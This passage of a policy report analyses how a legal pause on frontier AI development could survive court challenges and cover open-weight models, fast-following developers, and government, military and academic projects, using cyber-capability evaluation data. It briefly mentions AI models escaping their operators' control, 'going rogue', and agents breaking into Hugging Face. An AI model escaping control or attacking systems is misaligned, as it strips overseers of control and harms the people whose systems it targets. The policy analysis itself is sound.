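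3. Hear the company before the order binds it. American courts accept a later hearing in a real emergency, but Lin required specific proof of urgency, and a general appeal to national security did not satisfy her. Companies on a standing list will have had that hearing about their place on it, but not about the trigger itself, so the order should give them about ten days to dispute the capability finding while the pause runs.

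4. Consider costs and milder measures if the law asks for it. An agency can't do a full cost study in a few days, so the statute should say whether it must do one at all. Leaving the matter to a word like "appropriate" invites the argument that MetLife won. If the statute requires the regulator to consider milder measures, the regulator can prepare the comparison beforehand, setting a halt to training against closer monitoring or a ban on release alone.

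5. Prepare two versions of classified evidence. The company should receive an unclassified account with enough detail to answer, including its scores and the number of runs. The judge should receive the full file, since the DJI ruling shows what happens when a judge decides without it. This is hard to do in a hurry. A test that uses real attack methods may be almost entirely secret, so the regulator should arrange security clearances for outside lawyers before any trigger.

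6. Expect a request for interim relief on the first day, and have the evidence ready to oppose it.

### Interim relief in a six-month pause

The first five items mostly affect who wins the case. In a short pause the court's interim decision matters more, because it will usually settle whether the company stops work. That decision can be hard to predict. In the Anthropic cases, two federal courts considered the same dispute within two weeks of each other, and one suspended the Pentagon's action while the other refused.

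A paused developer in the United States should find it fairly easy to show irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit accepted that losses a company cannot recover from the government qualify, and a developer would add that its lost competitive position could not be restored. EU judges, by contrast, usually treat financial losses as reparable unless the company's survival is at stake. Whether a U.S. court suspends the pause would then depend on the strength of the case and the balance of harms. A regulator with a documented test showing that the developer's own model can attack hardened systems would be in a strong position on both. With only a compute band, it would be in a much weaker position and could not count on the deference that the D.C. Circuit showed to the military during a war.

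A wrong decision either way is hard to reverse. If the judge suspends the order, the developer may finish training a dangerous model and even publish its weights. If the judge refuses, a harmless company loses development time for the whole pause, even if it wins the case. A partial order reduces both risks. Amazon's suspension covered only one of the two duties it contested, and Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. A judge could similarly let a paused developer keep training up to the triggering model's level, under independent monitoring, but forbid it to release the result.

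The law should also send every challenge to one court. If a dozen listed developers sued in different places, one of them would probably find a judge willing to suspend the order, and the others would then argue that it was unfair to keep them bound. The TikTok law gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to it. The 2018 supply-chain law also sends companies there and gives them 60 days from notice to sue (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Sixty days is too long for a pause, and ten would be enough. Courts can move quickly when they have to, as the Supreme Court did when it decided the TikTok case a week after hearing it.

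Very short restrictions may escape review. The June licence requirement on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, far less than any court in the table took to reach a final judgment. American courts usually dismiss a case once the restriction has ended, though they make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur. An official who wanted to avoid review could therefore issue one short pause after another. A pause law should require new written reasons for each renewal and let a company continue its original lawsuit against the renewed order.

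## Dealing with open-weight models already released

A pause order that holds up in court may still do nothing about copies of a model that people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor or ban the users of those copies, or improve the safeguards, which users can remove. A pause can stop the next release, but its value depends partly on how close the published models already are to the dangerous capability.

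### How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the last date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have a higher score, the lag was six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

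In July AISI measured hacking skill alone. It gave two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both did worse on the simulated network. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It thinks the new figures slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

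President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025. That November, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public, and chose them all before seeing any results. Using a statistical method from school examinations that estimates model ability and task difficulty together, it scored V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly thirteen times the odds of solving a given task. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are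 open models*, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

For its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. A regulator therefore needs no legal power to obtain an open-weight model, but by the time it can download the weights, anyone else can too.

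Kimi K3 had the strongest reception of the open models. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It shook investors' confidence in the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and started an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

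The results of the security tests were more mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one run of ten. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, but had no verified solutions on the hardest set.

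Whether K3 had a "dangerous capability" therefore depends on how the threshold is worded. K3's one success in ten runs shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network unaided, and the difference from GPT-5.5's three in ten is not statistically significant. But K3 was far from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires attacks on hardened systems.

Later figures do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber benchmarks as of 16 October.

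| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, early 2026 | Best available each day | Leader of the time | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| British short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| British short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| British simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| US tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 |
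| US tests, all fields | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| US cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 |

If a closed model already on sale triggered a six-month pause, an open-weight model with similar capabilities could appear before the pause ended or soon after. The lag between closed and open-weight models is measured from one public release to another, so a pause triggered during internal testing would give a little more time.

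The screens for compute and company size would miss many of these developers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its speculative estimate for Grok 4, which is six months older, is 5 × 10^26, or about 86 times as much. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index, with 148 for K2.5 and 147 for Grok 4, but even a compute band reaching one and a half orders of magnitude below Grok 4 would have left K2.5 out. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, well below California's $500 million threshold. A regulator would have to use test results to cover such companies.

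### Who can still be bound, and what each could do

An order against the original developer is most useful before the weights are public. Moonshot planned eleven days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, and the British and American testers published their first findings after seven. A pause law could require such an interval by forbidding any developer above the testing line to publish weights until independent testers had finished. After publication, the developer can still close its hosted service, hold back updates and stop training a successor.

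Moonshot and Z.ai are in China, so Washington can reach them only indirectly. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. Restricting overseas computing slows the large pretraining runs behind future models but does not affect K3.

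The Chinese government may also restrict releases. On 16 October it proposed export controls on the weights and source code of advanced models. The draft's tests include 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while officials finish the rules. But the draft leaves out open-source technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. How much the rules restrain the next Kimi model will depend on how freely officials grant those licences.

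People who fine-tune a published model are harder to reach. The EU guidelines' one-third rule would exempt most of those a regulator worries about. For Kimi K2.5, a third of the original training compute is about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, which would cost around $3 million at the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier. Removing a model's refusals, or training it on a collection of software exploits, should take far less compute. For a pause over a specific skill, it would be better to forbid anyone to publish or sell a version with that skill improved or the model's safeguards removed, however little compute the change took. Officials could enforce this against companies and well-known publishers, but hardly against someone working in private.

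Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could delete a model's files, block re-uploads, and tell the regulator how many people had downloaded them. That would keep out casual users and make the model harder for newcomers to find. Anyone with a copy could still share it directly or through a platform abroad.

Cloud providers have more influence than the other three groups, at least over the largest models. Many people use open models through companies that run them on request. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these companies. They could stop serving a model, check who their customers are, or add monitoring that the original developer cannot. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, holding them in memory takes about two terabytes, or 25 H100 chips, so most attackers would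 have to rent the hardware. Criminals could rent abroad or use stolen accounts, and cloud providers' influence shrinks as small models improve. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

### Two ways to set the line against released models

One approach counts only the risk that a new model adds to what people can already download. The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, did this by exempting closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model from its export control on model weights. This approach makes sense because, if criminals can already run a model with a given skill, stopping a closed developer from selling that skill costs the developer a good deal and protects almost nobody.

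A limit tied to the best open-weight model rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger one. Suppose a pause allows any release that scores no more than 2 points above the best open-weight model on Epoch's index. If one laboratory publishes an open-weight model 2 points higher, the next release is measured against that model. After four such releases the limit has risen by 8 points, which was the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Every closed developer may then go 8 points further without improving its safeguards. A laboratory outside the regulator's reach could raise the limit alone, and so could a company under the pause that wanted looser limits and had an unreleased open model within the allowance.

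When the threshold is set relative to public models, a new release can raise it. Kimi K2.5 would raise a threshold based on capability but would hardly raise one based on training compute, because it was trained with so little. Later releases could raise the threshold under either measure, but the regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline on the day of the trigger, so that only models already public that day count towards it.

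The other approach treats a released model as crossing the threshold once better tools or further training raise its capabilities that far. There is good reason to expect such gains. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker with the same model could do the same, and a test that ignored such methods would have judged the model safer than it was.

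An open-weight model may cross a capability threshold after release, for example when an outsider builds a new harness for a year-old model. This is an awkward trigger for a general pause, because it could halt training at every large company while the model itself stayed available, and its developer may have done nothing since publication. A later crossing should instead put the original developer on the pause list, since its next model will probably be stronger, and involve hosts and cloud providers. It should also prompt an urgent warning to network defenders.

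The remaining safeguard is testing before publication, since developers of open-weight models, unlike closed developers, cannot repair a mistake after release. Testers should remove the model's refusals, put full effort into elicitation, and then check whether the model comes near the threshold, with some allowance for later improvement. How large the allowance should be is uncertain. Four to eight months' worth of progress is a lot, and a regulator who required it would ban some useful models for a danger that might never appear.

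### The White House decision to spare open-weight models

On 4 August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its voluntary review, set up under June's executive order, would not cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Press reports differed on whose models were exempt. A Bloomberg story in the Straits Times described Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described models made by US companies. Both would be right if the exemption covers all open weights, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's account suggests, but the framework has not been published. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American reports, added that open models that make a capability breakthrough might face review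 later.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and needed a flexible framework, because a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had processed it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that open models help both AI development and security. His company sells the chips that run them, but there is evidence for the security claim, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

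Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, told the outlet that this was overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot. Amodei has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would gain commercially if cheaper open rivals faced the same delays as its own products.

The exemption changed little for Chinese models, because Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer for an American review and CAISI can download its models anyway. For American open-weight models, the exemption gives up testing before publication, the only testing that could still prevent harm. The argument that open models lag behind the leaders supports leaving out weak models, but a capability threshold would do that without an exemption.

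The administration does not appear to have changed the exemption by early December. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found no case, as of mid-October, of Washington blacklisting Chinese developers for distilling American models. Washington was relying on procurement bans and efforts to strengthen American open models, while US companies added technical defences. The overseas computing rule followed in November. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that laboratories that want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security should publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, each after independent risk evaluations. That would bring back the test before release for American models, but only for companies that accept those terms.

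### Open-source models with systemic risk in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, except for models with systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft does little once a model's weights are public.

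It is hard to decide which open models qualify. Epoch's compute estimates for the best open-weight models of late 2025 and January 2026 are all below the Act's 10^25 line: 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Unless newer models have passed the line, the Commission would have to designate open models one by one, based on their capabilities. Counting registered business users would not help much, because companies can download weights without registering with the developer.

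If the Commission asked a designated provider to withdraw an open model under Article 93, the provider could remove its own copies and European hosts could stop offering the model, but copies already on customers' machines would keep working.

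## Covering developers a few months behind

A fast follower is a developer below the threshold that will probably reach it within months. It may be an open-weight developer, a smaller closed laboratory, or a large closed laboratory that started late. If a freeze binds only today's leaders, fast followers keep training, and one of them develops the dangerous capability a little later.

### How long rivals take to catch up

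In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each model had kept the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 17 models had led by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but often from one OpenAI model to another. In the scores Epoch AI used in September to study the index's trend, the leading company changed nine times over the same period, and OpenAI led for about 80% of it. Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, has since counted 12 changes between laboratories from March 2023 onwards. Some leads were tiny, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error.

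A pause depends more on how long it takes another company to match a leading model. Epoch's scores and release dates give this time for 16 of the 17 models. The median was about three months, with a range of 16 days to seven months. The longest wait followed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which no rival outscored until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. However, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 12 weeks, far inside the margin of error, so the wait was under three months if a near tie counts as catching up.

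Chinese companies have been further behind. Epoch AI found that their best models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed a little over four months earlier.

These dates are for public releases, so a rival may have had an equally good model internally before then. They also concern general ability, and Epoch AI computes a separate index for cyber skills. The little public evidence about a dangerous capability comes from one company, OpenAI. On 17 November, eleven weeks after placing GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, it launched GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts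 Sol at the Critical level too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. That is the cost of using the model, not of training it, and a rival would not have had OpenAI's methods. Still, the capability was no longer confined to the company's most expensive model.

### Forecasting arrival from compute

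A regulator could try to predict each follower's arrival. One method uses effective compute, which is the number of training operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. A developer that doubles its efficiency gains as much as one that doubles its operations. If a follower has a share *s* of the effective compute it needs, and each year its hardware grows by a factor *h* and its efficiency by a factor *e*, it arrives after

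12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln(*h* × *e*) months.

The efficiency factor is much less certain than the growth in hardware, so the table covers values from 3 to 60. As a rough check, Epoch's data show that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, scored ten points higher with about 5.5 × 10^23. That is 38 times fewer operations in 2.4 years, or about 4.6 times fewer each year. The true gain may be larger, since the newer model scored higher, or smaller, if larger models helped to produce its training data.

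The table assumes fivefold hardware growth and gives the months until arrival.

| Efficiency gain per year | Has a third of what it needs | Really has a ninth | Has a third, and its hardware doubles at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.9 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 16× | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 60× | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Uncertainty about where the follower starts matters more than uncertainty about efficiency. Going from 3× to 16× shortens the wait by two months, but Epoch's best compute estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction. A developer that seems to have a third of the compute it needs may already have enough, in which case a freeze on the leaders alone would miss it. Or it may have only a ninth and need up to ten months, in which case a six-month freeze could bind it unnecessarily.

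The last column shows that a pause can speed up the followers. If a pause idled the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and cloud companies rented them to a follower, that follower's hardware could double within weeks. Researchers might also leave a paused company for one that was still training. A pause order should therefore stop cloud companies from moving idle capacity to developers near the threshold. A pause that withdrew leading models would also slow followers in one way, because they could no longer train on those models' output.

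### Forecasting arrival from scores

The other method uses test scores and the field's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an Epoch AI analysis with an earlier starting point found about 15. At those rates, a developer 5 points behind would need 4.0 to 4.3 months to reach the current leading score. Progress may since have sped up. The leading score was 162 in June, and Globaia puts it at 174, about 5 points above Epoch's trend line for early December but still within the range Epoch predicted. If followers also advanced at the rate this rise implies, roughly 24 points a year, they would gain 5 points in two and a half months.

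Scores are uncertain too. In Epoch's September data, Google's best model was Gemini 3.7 Flash, 5.4 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch's ranges imply that the true gap was probably between 1.5 and 9 points, if the errors in the two scores are independent. At 14 points a year, Google would need roughly one to eight months to close that gap.

Suppose a regulator freezes, for six months, every developer it expects to reach the triggering model's level in that time. At 14 points a year, that means everyone within 7 points of the triggering model. A developer with a measured gap of 5.4 points would have about a one in four chance of actually being more than 7 points behind, in which case the freeze would bind it wrongly. A developer with a measured gap of 9 points would not be frozen, but would have about a one in five chance of actually being within 7 points. By the reasoning about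 the two errors, a 20% chance is enough to justify covering that developer if the harm from its arrival would be fifty times the loss from stopping it, but not if it would be only three times the loss.

Epoch's list can also be used to test such a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, on 7 August 2025. The table gives each rival's gap on that day, the forecast time to close it at 14 points a year, and the time the rival actually took to release a model that scored at least 150.

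| Developer | Points behind GPT-5 | Forecast in months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Google | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| Moonshot | 9.4 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Z.ai | No score yet | None | 8.0 |
| Thinking Machines | No model yet | None | 11.2 |

A six-month freeze based on the forecast would have bound xAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. Google and Anthropic caught up within six months, Anthropic with two days to spare. xAI missed the six-month mark by ten days and Alibaba by more than three months. A nine-month freeze would also have bound DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would have missed Meta and Z.ai, which both caught up after eight months, and bound Alibaba and DeepSeek unnecessarily. This comparison overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the scores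 and the trend both include data from after August 2025.

A regulator that looked only at capability scores would have left Meta alone in August 2025. Meta's best model was far behind the leading ones, but the company had a great deal of computing capacity and was rebuilding its research group. Thinking Machines, a start-up, had no scores to check. The regulator should therefore watch any developer that is close to the leaders in either scores or computing capacity, and separately watch well-funded companies that have released nothing.

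### Clauses that look ahead

Several laws already cover companies before they do what the law regulates. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology. A developer is therefore covered from the first day of a run intended to exceed that threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that stops just short of the threshold and then continues training the model will cross it. According to *California SB 53*, a law firm's guide (Acheson and Epstein, 2025), a developer once covered for a model stays covered for it.

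Intention is hard to prove, and the law doesn't cover a training run that a developer has planned but not begun. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Rivals have taken about three months to match a leading model, so a follower could cross a threshold and release its model between two summaries.

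The two-week notice period in the EU's AI Act starts as soon as a provider knows that its model will reach 10^25 operations. A recital explains that companies can know this before training ends because they reserve computing capacity well ahead. This is the best existing template for a notice duty because the period starts when the company knows, even if the model is unfinished. For a pause, however, it is too limited, since it produces one notice per model, at a threshold that the leading developers passed years ago. A follower would need to give notice again as it approached the triggering model's compute or test scores.

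Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper before it has an entrenched position, if it will foreseeably have one in the near future. The Commission may then impose only those gatekeeper duties needed to stop the company from gaining that position unfairly. The Commission is not known to have used this power. The idea suits developers a few months behind, since their duties could be lighter than a pause and aimed at the point when they catch up.

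Britain requires the longest forecast. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority must assess a company's market power over at least the next five years before giving it "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search, but left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep the question under review. A five-year forecast makes sense for market power, which changes slowly, but nobody can forecast AI capabilities that far ahead. The forecasts above were off by several months within a single year. A pause law should rely on forecasts only for the length of the pause plus the time that testing takes.

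### Reports from cloud providers

All these clauses rely on developers' own reports. Cloud companies could report independently on their customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters whenever a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down the machines used for training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

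The reporting threshold for a pause should be far below the compute used in a leading training run. The earlier example put the lower limit for testing at about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which about 3,000 H100s could perform in six months at 35% utilisation for roughly $26 million. Cloud providers could report any customer who reserved that much compute, and the regulator could add up the reservations of customers who spread their work over several providers. These reports would have identified a start-up like Thinking Machines before its first model if it rented its chips. They would not cover companies that train on their own machines.

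### Three ways to treat a follower

The regulator could bind followers at the same time as the leaders. It would not need to monitor their progress, and no company would get ahead during the pause. But this relies on a forecast, and the 2025 figures suggest that with a six-month forecast the regulator might wrongly bind two of four companies. The decision would also be hard to defend in court, since a trend line for the whole field is weak evidence about any one developer.

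Alternatively, followers could keep training under notice duties, and the pause would bind them only when they reached the threshold. They would report planned runs and new checkpoints, submit their strongest model for testing every month, and release nothing until it had passed. If a test took two weeks, a follower could be at most about six weeks past the threshold before the regulator stopped it. At the rate AISI measured for cyber skills, the length of task its model could complete would grow by about a quarter in that time. Even without a release, thieves could steal the model or the company could lose control of it internally, but this risk is much smaller than that of a follower that nobody is testing. The regulator could reduce it further by requiring tests every two weeks once a follower's scores came close to the threshold.

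The third choice is a ceiling for everyone, set at the triggering model's level. Followers would end up in the same place as under notice duties, but a ceiling also binds companies outside the notice group. A developer that the regulator has overlooked would break the rule by passing the threshold, which it would not do under notice duties, so the regulator could act the same day without first adding it to a list. However, there is still no common measure for setting a ceiling on a skill such as cyberattack.

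For most thresholds, the best arrangement is to pause the leading developers, require followers to give notice, and set a legal ceiling as a backstop for everyone else. Followers should stop at once only if the threshold is severe enough that a six-week delay could be disastrous, and then only until they complete their first tests.

### Whether it is fair to bind a laggard

A follower can object that its model has not crossed the threshold and that the state is restricting it because of a prediction. The restriction also hurts the follower more than the leader, because the leader can still sell the best product during a pause, while the follower loses months in which it might have caught up. If the pause is renewed several times, the ranking of developers on the day of the trigger could become permanent.

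One reply is that a pause is not a punishment. Health authorities quarantine people exposed to a disease without accusing them of anything, and many turn out to be healthy. The developer that triggers a pause may also have done nothing wrong, and may just have been the first to test carefully. If only that developer had to stop, companies would have even more reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

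The comparison with quarantine also supports part of the follower's objection. Quarantine is short, it depends on evidence that the particular person was exposed, and a negative test often ends it. A six-month freeze based on a forecast has none of these features. So the reply justifies stopping a follower for the few weeks that testing takes and imposing notice duties after that, but not freezing it for six months because companies like it usually improve by 14 points a year.

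Fairness also requires the same release conditions for the leader and its followers. If the leader adds safeguards and the regulator lets it sell its model, a follower that reaches the same level with equally good safeguards must be free to sell too. Otherwise the law would give the first company to build a dangerous capability an exclusive right to profit from it. The regulator should publish the conditions on the day of the trigger so that followers can start building the safeguards while they are still some months from the leader's level.

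## Exempting government, military and academic projects

Some groups that train large models will ask to be exempt from a pause. Government laboratories, armed forces and universities can argue that a pause meant for companies racing to sell products should not stop their work. So can the safety researchers who have to find out what went wrong with the triggering model. Lawmakers have already accepted some of these arguments in laws that require reports and risk assessments. An exemption from those laws does limited harm, but under a pause, an exempt project could be the only one in the country still training a more capable model.

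### The clauses that exist

| Law or proposal | Government and military work | Academic and research work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research |
| California SB 53 | Leaves lawful federal activity out of "catastrophic risk" | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Excludes accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research |
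| FRONTIER Act | Same as California | No exemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No exemption | Excludes entities whose technology is for personal, academic or non-commercial use only |
| Anthropic's framework | No exemption, but recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's | No exemption |

The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the Act applies if a company supplies the same system to an army and to hospitals. The research exemption also depends on purpose, so it covers a company's laboratory as well as a university's.

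The American clauses on federal activity exclude certain risks, but they do not exempt a company because the government is its customer. As Gluck shows, the two state laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out risks from lawful federal activity. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, copies this exclusion. It would have greater consequences there, because the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Deaths in a lawful military strike would presumably not count towards that risk. But the bill doesn't specify whether a company training a model for the Pentagon is taking part in federal activity, and a contractor facing a suspension would argue that it is. A pause law should state that training a model for the government does not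 count as federal activity.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has no exemption for government work and hardly needs one, because no government department earns enough from AI to be covered. The Act would cover a large company that sells to the armed forces, and it directs officials updating its definitions to consider the need to cover entities that could advance AI in national security. Its academic exemption is loose, because a well-funded non-profit laboratory could build a very dangerous model and still qualify as "non-commercial".

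The scope provisions in the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June contain no exemption for government, military or academic projects. They would also require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The draft bill based on the framework would let only a federal judge halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development or use. So the Pentagon could not stop a contractor's model on its own authority, even if it discovered the danger first.

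### Government laboratories

Government testers have the best claim to an exemption. A pause on "related research" could stop the elicitation work of the British and American institutes, and Congress may want more of this work during a pause. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, that would require frontier developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models. Officials may also need a paused model to defend public networks against attacks.

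An exemption for "the government" would let a state train its own frontier model while private developers were paused, and that model could be stolen or escape its operators' control just as a company's could. The exemption should therefore cover evaluation and defensive use of existing models, but not training that makes a model more capable.

It is also hard to say which laboratories count as part of the government. The US Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit company, run it as a partnership. Oak Ridge could plausibly qualify for a government exemption, an academic one, or neither.

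### Armed forces and their suppliers

Armed forces say they cannot stop while an adversary continues, and cannot describe their work to a civilian regulator. Secrecy justifies less than a full exemption. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer that supplies a model confidentially for national-security reasons may delay publishing its safety report, but must send the report to the Commerce Department by the time it supplies the model. A regulator with staff who hold security clearances could likewise oversee military work confidentially during a pause.

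The argument from rivalry is stronger, but it also applies to a pause on companies, and its strength depends on what the pause stops. If the pause halts training but leaves existing models in service, the armed forces keep everything they already use and lose six months of improvements. That loss could matter in a war, but it is much smaller than "disarming" suggests.

A military exemption matters more than a government or academic one because private companies train the models that armed forces use. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists Pentagon agreements this year with Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. The list includes three of the five leading American developers (Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm). If a Pentagon contract were enough for an exemption, a pause might bind only the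 other two, Anthropic and Meta. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

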